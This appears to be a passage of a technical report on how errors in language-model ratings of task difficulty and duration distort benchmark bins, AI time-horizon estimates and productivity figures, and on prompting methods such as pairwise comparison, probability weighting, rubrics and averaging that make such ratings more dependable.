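Inaccurate ratings did little damage in the training experiments, because GRPO only needs problems that are neither far too easy nor far too hard. In an evaluation, however, the ratings become part of the result. Researchers use them to sort a benchmark into easy and hard tasks, to place tasks on a time axis, and to add up the time AI saves. An error that matters a lot in one of these uses can hardly matter at all in another.

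### Sorting a benchmark into bins

Ratings only have to put tasks in the right order if each bin is a fixed share of the benchmark, such as the harder half. For a bin with a fixed boundary, such as "tasks over four hours", the values must also be accurate. GPT-5 never labeled any of the reading and writing questions "hard", so a benchmark sorted by its labels would have had an empty "hard" bin, even though GPT-5 ordered the questions moderately well.

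Ranking tasks in the wrong order shrinks the measured difference in success between difficulty bins. Suppose a model solves 90% of the truly easier half of a benchmark and 40% of the harder half. If success falls steadily with difficulty and the rating errors are random, the measured gap is roughly the true gap multiplied by the correlation between the ratings and true difficulty. At a correlation of 0.44, GPT-4.1's average on the four exams, the gap falls from 50 points to 22, with success rates of 76% on the half rated easier and 54% on the half rated harder. A reader would think the model is much better at hard tasks than it is.

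Even perfect completion times wouldn't always produce useful bins. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, allowing a nonlinear relation between human time and difficulty for AI. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises steadily outside that range. AI success rates on 5-minute and 20-minute tasks should therefore be similar.

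### The time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the human task length at which it succeeds half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model works, since models usually finish much faster than people, as METR points out. To find it, METR has a model attempt each task several times and fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes people, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Rasch formula with log t as the difficulty, log h as the ability, and an added slope, β. When β is 1, the odds of success are h/t. A model with a four-hour horizon then has odds of 4 to 1 (80%) on a one-hour task and 1 to 4 (20%) on a 16-hour task.

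The same curve gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.6, which makes the 80% horizon a tenth of the 50% horizon. To get a trend, METR fits a straight line to the log horizons of successive models against their release dates. On recent data, the fitted horizon doubles about every four months, according to *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*.

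This use requires actual time values, because researchers read the horizon off the time axis. If every time estimate is twice as long as it should be, every horizon will also be twice as long, but the doubling time will still be correct. Errors that differ between short and long tasks can distort both the horizons and the doubling time.

METR timed people on most of its tasks, typically with about four attempts each, but had to use an expert's estimate for 29% of them. Timing people is slow and expensive, and Liu and colleagues argue that human studies can't keep up with new benchmarks. A model's time estimates are therefore an attractive substitute, but their errors would add to those of an already imprecise measure. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

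### Random errors flatten the curve

If the recorded times contain random errors, the tasks recorded as long will include some shorter ones with overestimated times, so a model will solve more of them than it would if the times were accurate. The tasks recorded as short will include some longer ones, so the model will solve fewer of them. Both effects flatten the fitted curve.

If the log times have a reliability of 0.8, a task's true log time is on average 80% as far from the benchmark's average as its recorded log time is. The table uses invented numbers to show roughly how this affects a model's result when the typical task takes an hour.

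| | True times | Times with random error |
|---|---|---|
| Slope β | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 50% horizon | 4 hours | 5.7 hours |
| 80% horizon | 24 minutes | 19 minutes |

The 50% horizon rises here because it is longer than the typical task. The same error would shorten a weak model's 15-minute horizon to about 11 minutes. Random error therefore exaggerates the differences between weak and strong models. In this example, horizons that actually double every six months would seem to double every 4.8 months.

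METR's own data show similar effects for strong models. METR (2026) found that 80% of its expert estimates were within a factor of four of the true task length. To estimate the effect of these errors, METR added random error to the times, measured how far the horizons moved, and extrapolated back to times with no error. This correction lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised its 80% horizon by 9%. The correction is very uncertain, because adding about as much error as the times already contained sometimes changed nothing and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. The 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5 barely changed.

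A few badly misplaced tasks can also lengthen a strong model's horizon. In another test, METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The model's record improved, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on very easy tasks make the fitted logistic curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. A rater can create the same kind of failure by mistaking a long task for a five-minute one.

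### Compression slows the apparent trend

Compressed estimates can have the opposite effect on the trend. As an illustration, suppose a rater pulls every estimate halfway towards one hour on a log scale, so that its estimate in hours is the square root of the true time. It gives a 16-hour task 4 hours and a 15-minute task 30 minutes. A model that solves half of all 16-hour tasks then appears to have a four-hour horizon. If true horizons double every six months, starting from one hour, the results look like this:

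| Month | True horizon | Horizon from compressed estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 6 | 2 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 12 | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| 18 | 8 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 24 | 16 hours | 4 hours |

The apparent doubling time is 12 months. From month 24, the true trend takes 20 more months to reach a horizon of 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work, while the compressed trend takes 64. The tasks are ranked in the correct order throughout, so a rank correlation would not reveal the error.

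This example assumes a fixed rule, under which a task rated at 4 hours always takes 16. When compression comes from missing information instead, the tasks that a sensible rater puts at 4 hours do take about 4 hours on average. The curve is still too flat, but it crosses 50% in the right place. However, if the rater rarely gives estimates above 8 hours, finding a 16-hour horizon requires extrapolation.

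The compression in Claude's estimates for the software tickets could be of either kind. A researcher could tell which by fitting a line that predicts the log of the true time from the log of the estimate. A slope of 1 means that the estimates can be taken at face value on average, while the illustration above has a slope of 2. Anthropic didn't publish the slope for Claude's estimates.

### From time saved to national productivity

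Anthropic's productivity estimate adds up time savings across the US economy. It starts from O*NET, a US government database of the tasks that make up each occupation. For each task that appeared often enough in the conversations, Anthropic took the median of Claude's estimates of the time with and without AI, and calculated the logarithm of their ratio. It then weighted the gains:

total gain = sum of (occupation's share of US wages × task's share of working time × ln(time without AI / time with AI))

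Claude also estimated the shares of working time, for example that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. Anthropic assumed no gain for tasks that didn't appear in the data. It justified the sum with Hulten's theorem, a result in economics which implies that a small improvement in one activity raises the output of the whole economy in proportion to that activity's share of costs. Assuming that everyone would adopt AI within ten years and that the models would not improve, Anthropic estimated that labour productivity would rise by 1.8% a year.

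Over ten years, 1.8% a year comes to a total gain of about 0.18 on the log scale. Since an 80% saving is a gain of 1.61, the tasks with gains must account for about 11% of wages. These figures make it possible to see, very roughly, what happens if the true savings are smaller:

| Time saved on these tasks | Gain per task | Implied productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.61 | 1.8% |
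| 60% | 0.92 | 1.0% |
| 40% | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| 26% | 0.30 | 0.3% |

Anthropic lists earlier controlled trials in which AI saved 56%, 40%, 26% or 14% of the time, or made work slower, though many of them tested older models. It also names two errors that would inflate its own estimated savings. First, Claude tends to overestimate how long work takes without AI. If its estimates were twice the true time, an apparent saving of 80% would really be 60%, and the growth figure would drop from 1.8% to about 1.0%. Second, the calculation leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's work after the conversation ends. If a task with an apparent saving of 80% takes 18 minutes with Claude, another 18 minutes of checking would also reduce the saving to 60%.

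Errors in the two time estimates would cancel in the ratio only if they multiplied both times by the same factor. There is little reason to expect this, because Claude estimated the times with different prompts, one about a professional's hours and the other about the user's minutes. The test on software tickets covered only the estimates of time without AI.

Compression matters less here than for a time horizon. The gains are logarithms, so overestimates of short tasks and underestimates of long ones partly cancel in the sum. Better-paid occupations carry more weight in that sum, and Anthropic found that they tend to have longer tasks, so compression probably makes the total slightly too low. It distorts comparisons between occupations more than it distorts the total.

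Random errors also partly cancel, but only on the log scale. If an estimate is equally likely to be twice the true time or half of it, the average log error is zero, but the average estimate in hours is 25% too high. Adding up hours saved instead of log gains would therefore inflate the total.

Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) later revised Anthropic's calculation in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, multiplying each task's gain by Claude's success rate on it. This lowered the annual figure from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2 for conversations in the Claude app and 1.0 for requests that businesses send through the programming interface (API). In a separate estimate without this adjustment, they assumed that the tasks within a job depend fairly strongly on each other, so that the ones AI doesn't speed up become bottlenecks. The figure was then 0.7 to 0.9 points.

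The choice of which tasks to count had a larger effect than either of these. The revised calculation used tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations. Including every task that appeared at least 15 times would have given about 5 points a year. Appel and colleagues chose the limit of 200 because it reproduced the earlier result of 1.8, so the match between the two studies doesn't confirm that number.

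### A new rater can look like a change in the tasks

Anthropic publishes these measures every few months to track how people's use of AI changes. If it replaces the rating model between two reports, the numbers can change even if the conversations don't.

Changing the rating model has shifted results on a measure other than difficulty. For the September 2025 edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify whether users were delegating work to Claude (automation) or collaborating with it. The previous edition had used Sonnet 3.7. When the researchers ran both models on the same conversations, Sonnet 4 classed 49% as automation and Sonnet 3.7 classed 45%.

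In the January 2026 edition, the share of automation fell by four percentage points, and the rating model changed again, from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. The report attributes the fall to changes in how people use Claude and suggests new product features as a cause. That may be right, but the previous change of rating model had an effect of the same size, so the new model could also explain the fall. The report calls such effects modest but does not compare the two models' ratings of the same conversations.

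The same caution applies to small changes in estimated time. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the average time people would need without AI had fallen by about two minutes since November, or about 1% of the November average of 3.1 hours. The change is statistically significant because each sample has a million conversations, but trivially rewording the prompt in the AgentTime experiments moved the average estimate by about 3%.

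Larger shifts are possible. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared older and newer versions of several models on essay scoring, and all five updates changed how strict the scores were. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 raised the weighted kappa with human scores by 0.03 to 0.06, and moving on to Sonnet 4.6 lowered it by 0.09 to 0.13. A team that always used the newest version would have ended up with less accurate scores than it started with. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) adds that models used to label social-science data err in different directions, so a researcher who switches partway through a project might reverse the conclusion. (When the models in the study by Vaugrante and Hagendorff marked answers as right or wrong, switching models changed the share of mistakes that were too lenient by up to 56 percentage points.)

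The remedy for a change of model depends on how the ratings have changed. A team can find out by having the old and new models rate the same set of items. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends a correction only when all the scores have moved together. For example, if a new model's time estimates are all 20% longer, dividing by 1.2 restores the old scale. If the order of some items has changed, no single formula can restore it, and the team has to rate the old items again with the new model. If the new model can no longer tell the items apart, the team shouldn't use its scores.

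### One model as rater and test subject

Random errors in ratings are unrelated to which tasks a model solves. But when the same model rates the tasks and takes the test, its rating errors may be related to which tasks it solves, because whatever makes a task confusing can affect both the model's rating and its answer.

In an invented benchmark, 100 tasks each take people two hours. Models A and B each solve 50 of them, and B's successes are independent of A's. Model A also provides the time estimates. It rates the tasks it can solve as straightforward, so it estimates one hour for each of those and four hours for each of the rest.

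| Estimated time | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 0% | 50% |

Models A and B did equally well on tasks of equal length, but A now seems to succeed on every short task and fail every long one, while B's success seems unrelated to task length. Real ratings are much less closely tied to a model's own results than in this example, even for GPT-5, whose link was the strongest among the 21 models on the exams.

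The opposite link is also possible. A model that overlooks a trap in a question may rate the question as easy and then get it wrong, which adds failures at the short end of the axis and flattens the curve.

Errors linked to the outcome can distort an estimate more than a larger number of random errors. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) showed this in a simulated drug trial, in which annotators labelled whether patients had suffered side effects. Random labelling errors gave an estimated drug effect of 0.62, which was too small. An annotator who missed side effects mainly among treated patients gave 0.37, and one who missed them mainly among untreated patients gave 1.43, which was much too large. Both annotators were more accurate overall than the one with random errors.

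Using a different model as the rater should weaken the link, but it may not remove it. On text-labelling tasks, *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that models agreed with each other more than with people's labels, as they also did on the exam questions. Asking one rater many times won't help much. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that repeated samples from a judge add little when its errors are correlated.

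Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues calculated time horizons from real use by having Claude estimate how long its work would have taken a person and judge whether it had succeeded. For API requests, success fell from about 60% on tasks under an hour to 45% on tasks over five hours, and a straight line through the results crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. For conversations in the app, the line crossed 50% at 19 hours, which Appel and colleagues describe as an extrapolation.

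Appel and colleagues fitted these lines to averages over many conversations, using only kinds of task that appeared at least 100 times. Averaging removes most of the random error, but not the errors that Claude makes every time. The 19-hour horizon is especially sensitive to those errors because the line is nearly flat. Claude judged 67% of the app conversations successful, and their average estimated length was 3.1 hours. If the line passes near that point, it falls by only about one percentage point per hour, so if Claude overestimated success rates by five points, the horizon would be about 14 hours.

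The prompt may also make the time estimates depend on whether Claude succeeds. The version that Anthropic published in November, which the later report used with minimal changes, asks for the time a professional would need for the tasks "done by the Assistant". When Claude fails and produces only part of the work, its estimate might be shorter than the time the whole task would take. More failures would then fall among the tasks rated as short, which would flatten the line and lengthen the horizon. Nobody has tested whether this happens.

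The API figure of 3.5 hours is fairly close to METR's horizon of about two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, METR gave every model the same software tasks, while Claude's users choose what to ask. Appel and colleagues note that people may avoid requests they expect to fail. They also note that people may bring harder work to a better model, in which case its horizon on this measure might not rise at all.

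## Which ways of asking give more dependable ratings?

The easiest way to get more dependable ratings is to write a clearer prompt. On the Brazilian exam, all seven models ranked the questions by difficulty more accurately when the prompt stated who the students were and what the numbers meant. A user can also ask which of two items is harder, use the model's probabilities instead of its single answer, supply a rubric, or average the ratings from several prompts.

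### Eight ways of asking about the same items

Kolesnikova and colleagues tested several of these changes together on primary-school mathematics items from an online platform for Dutch pupils. The items covered six areas: addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, order of operations, and word problems. They took 60 items from each area. Most of the platform's items are easy, so they drew 15 of the 60 from each quarter of the difficulty ranking.

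GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3 235B judged all the items. In the absolute format, the model estimated the share of pupils who solved an item, from 0 to 1, to one decimal place. In the pairwise format, it chose which of two items was harder for an average pupil. In each format, the researchers used either the model's single answer or its probabilities, and either included or left out two example items with known results, one easy and one hard. Every prompt gave the school grade, the area and the time limit, and the models gave no explanations with their answers.

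### Turning comparisons into scores

One comparison only produces a winner. The Bradley-Terry model turns many comparisons into a difficulty score b for each item, using this formula:

P(item i is judged harder than item j) = exp(b_i) / (exp(b_i) + exp(b_j))

This equals 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_i − b_j))), the Rasch formula with a second item in place of the student. A program finds the scores that make the observed results most likely.

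Suppose a model judges A harder than B in 9 of 12 comparisons, and B harder than C in 8 of 12. The odds are 3 to 1 and 2 to 1. If we set C's score at 0, B's is ln 2, or 0.69, and A's is ln 6, or 1.79. The model never compared A with C, but the scores imply odds of 6 to 1, so it should judge A harder than C 86% of the time.

Kolesnikova and colleagues compared each of the 60 items in an area with every other, which takes 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 comparisons per area. When every pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry scores put the items in the same order as a simple count of how often each was judged harder. The Bradley-Terry model is more useful when each item is compared with only some of the others, because a simple count would make an item compared mostly with easy ones look harder than it is.

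### Scores weighted by probability

When a model answers 0.7, it writes a 0, a decimal point and a 7 as separate tokens. Some services also return the probabilities of the other tokens it might have written. Kolesnikova and colleagues combined them like this:

score = P(starts with 1) + P(starts with 0) × (sum of each decimal × its probability)

Suppose the answer for one item has a 95% chance of starting with 0, and the next digit is then 6 (10%), 7 (60%) or 8 (30%). The average decimal is 0.72, so the score is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.72, or 0.734. Another item whose most likely answer is also 0.7 will usually get a slightly different weighted score, so fewer items tie.

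At a temperature of 1, this score is roughly the average a user would get by running the prompt very many times, so users who can't see a model's probabilities can approximate the score by averaging repeated answers. The match isn't exact because the services returned only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Averaging repeated answers is probably also better than using the probabilities when a model reasons first, because the reasoning has usually determined the number before the model writes it.

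In the pairwise format, the probabilities count as fractions of a win. If the model gives item A a 70% chance of being harder, A gets 0.7 of a win and B gets 0.3.

### Comparisons against absolute ratings

The table shows the rank correlation with the pupils' results, averaged over the three models and six areas:

| | Single answer | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute, no examples | 0.486 | 0.625 |
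| Absolute, two examples | 0.580 | 0.672 |
| Pairwise, no examples | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| Pairwise, two examples | 0.708 | 0.723 |

Plain pairwise comparison beat every version of the absolute rating. The gain over the plain absolute rating was largest for addition (from 0.43 to 0.84) and word problems (from 0.25 to 0.62). When the absolute ratings used both probabilities and examples, though, the gap for GPT-4o and DeepSeek was only about 0.03, which could be chance.

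The test of the two plain formats was also uneven. An absolute rating came from one request, while each item's pairwise score came from 59. The absolute answers could take only 11 values, so many of the 60 items must have tied. Using probabilities removes most of the ties and much of the random variation without changing the question. This improved the absolute format's result from 0.486 to 0.625, which closed more than half of the gap with the pairwise format. The rest of the gap may exist because comparing items is easier, since the model doesn't need to know how good the pupils are. Averaging over 59 different prompts may also contribute. An experiment that gave both formats the same number of requests could separate these explanations.

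Examples helped the absolute ratings of GPT-4o and DeepSeek, did little for Qwen's, and slightly lowered the pairwise results. This may be because examples mainly show what the numbers on the scale mean, which a comparison doesn't require. Examples don't reliably improve even absolute ratings, since they made the order worse for most models on the Brazilian exam and barely changed Claude's time estimates.

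### Harder questions and better models

Comparisons also helped on medical exams, but the gain was smaller. Xiong and colleagues had six models with downloadable weights rate and compare questions from the USMLE and the PANCE. Comparisons gave the higher rank correlation in 11 of the 12 model-exam pairs. For Gemma 4 31B, the best of the six, the correlation rose from 0.35 with ratings to 0.42 with comparisons on the USMLE, and from 0.41 to 0.44 on the PANCE.

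The choice of model mattered at least as much as the way of asking. On the PANCE, Gemma 4's plain ratings beat the comparisons of all five other models. Claude Opus 5, with one plain rating per question, did about as well on both exams as the best combination of the smaller models' comparisons, ratings and answers. So someone with a limited budget might gain more from a better model than from thousands of comparisons. Exam boards may not have that option, because their security rules can forbid sending unreleased questions to an outside company.

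Ballon and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the difficulty of questions. The resulting rankings had correlations of 0.51 and 0.56 with people's results on 787 Cambridge reading questions, but only 0.16 and 0.32 on an Indian engineering entrance exam, where 34 questions were too few to show much. On 1,876 competition algebra problems the correlations were 0.78 and 0.80, but these were with difficulty labels, some of which GPT-4o had assigned. The models' plain ratings put those problems in nearly the same order as the comparisons did (a correlation of about 0.9), so comparing can't have added much there.

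Comparisons have their own weakness, because the order of the two items affects the choice. In the medical study, swapping them changed the model's answer for 14% to 31% of pairs, depending on the model and the exam. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes the same bias in models' probabilities. A model that gives A a 70% chance of being harder when A comes first should still give A 70% when B comes first, but often doesn't. Xiong and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders and gave each item half a win when the answers conflicted. Kolesnikova and colleagues chose the order at random, which takes half as many comparisons but leaves the bias in the results as random error.

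### How many comparisons are enough?

GPT-4o's 360 absolute ratings without examples cost Kolesnikova and colleagues $0.16 and took about five minutes. The comparisons cost $5.32 and took almost two hours. (The paper's cost table counts 7,020 comparisons, although six areas with 1,770 each make 10,620. At the same price, the full number would have cost about $8.)

These sums are small, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. A benchmark of 1,000 items has 499,500 pairs, though most of them are unnecessary. Xiong and colleagues gave each question about 40 opponents, then recalculated the scores with fewer. For most models, 10 to 15 opponents per question gave about 95% of the correlation with examinees' results that they got with about 40. Ten opponents each for 1,000 items takes 5,000 pairs, or 10,000 requests if the model sees both orders.

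Ballon and colleagues settled on 36 comparisons per item for the algebra problems and 66 for the reading questions. They needed more because they used a stricter test, requiring that the scores had nearly stopped changing. Small amounts of remaining noise have less effect on a correlation with real results. By the attenuation formula, scores with a reliability of 0.90 already achieve 95% of the correlation that noise-free scores would.

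Extra comparisons don't help much when a model judges difficulty poorly. On the USMLE, Gemma 3 27B's correlation was 0.16 when each question was compared with five others and 0.17 when each was compared with 40.

Which items are compared with each other also affects how dependable the scores are. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) warns that scores can become unstable when comparisons are few or poorly connected. In the extreme case, if a benchmark's algebra items are never compared with its geometry items, nothing links the two sets of scores. An item that wins all its comparisons also has no finite best score, because a higher score always fits the results better. Xiong and colleagues kept the scores finite by adding a small penalty for extreme values.

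### Comparisons give no absolute level

Adding 5 to every Bradley-Terry score changes none of the predicted results, because only differences between scores enter the formula. A set of easy sums and a set of olympiad problems could therefore get the same range of scores. The spread of scores depends on how consistently the model picks the same winners, so it doesn't measure how much the items differ in difficulty for pupils. Comparisons alone aren't enough to predict what percentage of a class will solve an item or how many hours a task will take.

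Anchor items, whose difficulty is already known, can supply the missing level. Kolesnikova and colleagues suggest including them in the comparisons but didn't test this. Suppose one anchor has a score of −1 and 80% of pupils solve it, while another has a score of 1 and 40% solve it. Their log odds of success are 1.39 and −0.41. A new item with a score of 0 lies halfway between them, so its estimated log odds are 0.49, which means about 62% of pupils would solve it. In practice a team would fit a line through many anchors, because with only two, an error in either would distort every estimate.

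### Rubrics and separate demands

A rubric describes each level of a scale, so the model doesn't have to infer what a 3 means. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics and also splits difficulty into 18 demands: 11 abilities such as logical reasoning, five fields of knowledge, how unusual an item is, and how long it takes.

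For each of the 18 demands, the rubric describes six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 or above, with three example items per level. Each step up is meant to reduce the share of people who could solve the item roughly tenfold. The 18 ratings form the item's demand profile. For example, in one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box, and the solver must say where Sally will look. This might be rated 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks with this rubric, reasoning step by step before each of its 289,944 ratings.

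To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 50 items for each demand, with three people rating each item. They discussed any item on which their ratings differed by two or more levels and settled the rest by majority vote. GPT-4o's agreement with the final human ratings, measured by the r_WG index, averaged 0.86 and was lowest for knowledge of applied sciences, at 0.75. Agreement among the human raters before discussion averaged 0.83.

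An r_WG of 0.86 sounds like near-perfect agreement, but the index is lenient. It compares the variance of the ratings of an item with the variance that random answers would have. The paper names the index without printing a formula. The standard one is

r_WG = 1 − s² / ((A² − 1) / 12)

where s² is the variance of the ratings of one item and A is the number of levels. With six levels, the variance of random answers is 35/12, or 2.92.

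| Gap between two raters | s² | r_WG |
|---|---|---|
| 0 levels | 0 | 1 |
| 1 level | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 2 levels | 2 | 0.31 |

An average of 0.86 could mean that GPT-4o matched the people exactly on 80% of items and was two levels off on the rest, or that it was one level off on 82% of items. That is a large difference because each level on the scale stands for a factor of ten.

The index can also reward a rater who always plays safe. If the true levels were evenly divided among 2, 3 and 4, a rater who answered 3 every time would get an r_WG of 0.89. Zhou and colleagues reduced this risk by aiming for at least three items from every level in each sample. (One passage of the paper calls the 0.86 a Spearman correlation, which would be stronger evidence, but the figures are the same as those in its table of r_WG values, so this is probably a slip.)

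The profiles' ability to predict results is more convincing. In the version that *Nature* published under the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) trained a separate program for each of 15 language models to predict which items the model would solve. The programs' average AUROC was 0.838 when they used demand profiles and a measure of how easy each item was to guess, 0.729 when they used a single difficulty rating from 1 to 5 by GPT-4o, and 0.704 when GPT-4o had a rubric for that single rating. The gain therefore seems to come from asking about separate demands, not from describing the levels. The average was still 0.803 when Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model that agreed less well with the people, rated the separate demands.

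Part of that gain may come from the program using the eighteen numbers to identify which benchmark an item comes from. It could then learn how well a model does on each benchmark without learning much about difficulty. In the hardest test, on material kept out of the training data, the profiles had an AUROC of 0.747, compared with 0.711 for the best of the simpler schemes. The method also needs a record of which items each model has solved, and it predicts models' failures, not people's.

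### Averaging over prompts

Averaging several ratings of the same item cancels part of the random error. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings, where r is the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Anthropic's time estimates had a correlation of at least 0.89 between wordings. Averaging four wordings with that reliability gives 4 × 0.89 / (1 + 3 × 0.89), or 0.97. When ratings are less reliable to begin with, averaging helps more:

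| Reliability of one rating | Average of 2 | Average of 4 | Average of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The formula assumes that the wordings are equally reliable and that their errors are independent. For time estimates, averaging the logarithms makes sense because it keeps one very long estimate from dominating the average.

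Averaging ratings from several wordings doesn't remove errors that all the wordings share. If a task takes an hour and four wordings give estimates of 1.7, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.3 hours, the average of 2 hours is more stable than any single estimate but still twice the true time. Likewise, averaging compressed estimates gives a compressed average. Noise from wording probably explained little of the error in Claude's estimates of the software tickets, so averaging four wordings would have improved them very little while requiring four times as many queries. Using several models can cancel some errors that one model makes consistently, but on the exam questions, shared mistakes limited even the best ensemble.

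Subasic and colleagues tested averaging on ratings of text quality, which had changed a great deal when the prompt was reworded. On the three datasets with public human ratings, the default prompt's ratings had a correlation of 0.42 to 0.49 with people's, and the average over five paraphrases had a correlation of 0.54 or 0.55. Taking the most common of the five ratings did worse than averaging, at 0.44 to 0.47. Accepting a rating only if more than half of the prompts agreed on it gave 0.55 to 0.63, but this rule seems to leave out items without a majority, which made up 41% of the items rated on scales with more than two options. The study didn't compare five paraphrases with five repeats of one prompt, so some of the gain may come from asking more often.

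To save money, they trained a small language model to predict whether the first rating would match the majority. If it predicts a match, the system stops after one request. Otherwise, it tries the other paraphrases. They report that this recovers 86% of the decisions made by full averaging, with about two requests per item instead of five.

The figure of two requests per item is probably too low for ratings on a scale. It was calculated as if the first rating always matched the majority, so that extra requests came only from false alarms. On scales with more than two options, the first rating matched only 44% of the time. Applying the predictor's published error rates to that share gives about three requests per item. The predictor also needed about 370,000 training examples, so this approach only suits a team with a very large number of items to rate.

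### Finding the doubtful ratings

A team can also save effort by sending only the most doubtful ratings to a person. Ehara (2026) tried this in *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment*, using difficulty ratings of 10,004 English sentences. Two models rated each sentence on the six-level scale that language schools use, from A1 for beginners to C2.

Ehara's method uses a separate, smaller model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its content. It then finds the direction in which these numbers change between the two levels the rater used most, and flags sentences whose rating doesn't fit their position along that direction. When the method used the best of these smaller models, a human expert disagreed with 85% to 100% of the 20 ratings it ranked as most suspicious in each test.

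That is less impressive than it sounds, because the human experts seem to have disagreed with more than half of all the ratings. Over the whole set, the AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.61, compared with 0.54 to 0.57 using the rating model's own token probabilities. Ehara also cautions that the method may not work for mathematics or science, where the wording of a question reveals less about its difficulty. The arithmetic study by La Hadi and colleagues showed that inconsistent answers aren't a dependable warning sign either.

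### Checking a difficulty rater

No way of asking removes every kind of error, so a team should test its own combination of model and prompt. It needs 100 to 200 anchor items, whose difficulty is already known, that match the items it wants to rate in kind and range of difficulty. The known difficulty should be measured by whatever matters for the team's purpose, such as the share of students who succeed, hours of work or a model's pass rate. Unpublished results are best, because a model may have memorised published ones.

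1. Run the same prompt on every anchor item about five times. The differences between runs show how much the ratings change by chance, which is the baseline for the next two steps.
2. Write three or four prompt variants and have someone check that they ask for the same thing. Compare the average rating as well as the order of the items. Add one prompt that should change the ratings, such as one about younger students, and make sure that it does.
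3. Ask for the ratings on a second scale with equivalent end points, such as 0 to 1 instead of 0% to 100%. Map both onto the same range and see whether they differ by more than the repeated runs did.
4. Compare the ratings with the known difficulties, using rank correlation for the order and the average error for the level. If the team is choosing between prompts, it should choose with half of the anchors and measure accuracy with the other half. Small differences mean little, because a correlation of 0.5 from 100 items has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.63.
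5. Group the anchors into bands by their ratings, and compare the average rating in each band with the average true value. (Grouping them by true difficulty would make almost any imperfect rater look compressed.) If items rated at 80% correct are really solved by 60% of students, while items rated at 30% are solved by 35%, subtracting a constant from every rating would fix one band and make the other worse. The team would need a separate correction for each band, or a curve fitted to the anchors.
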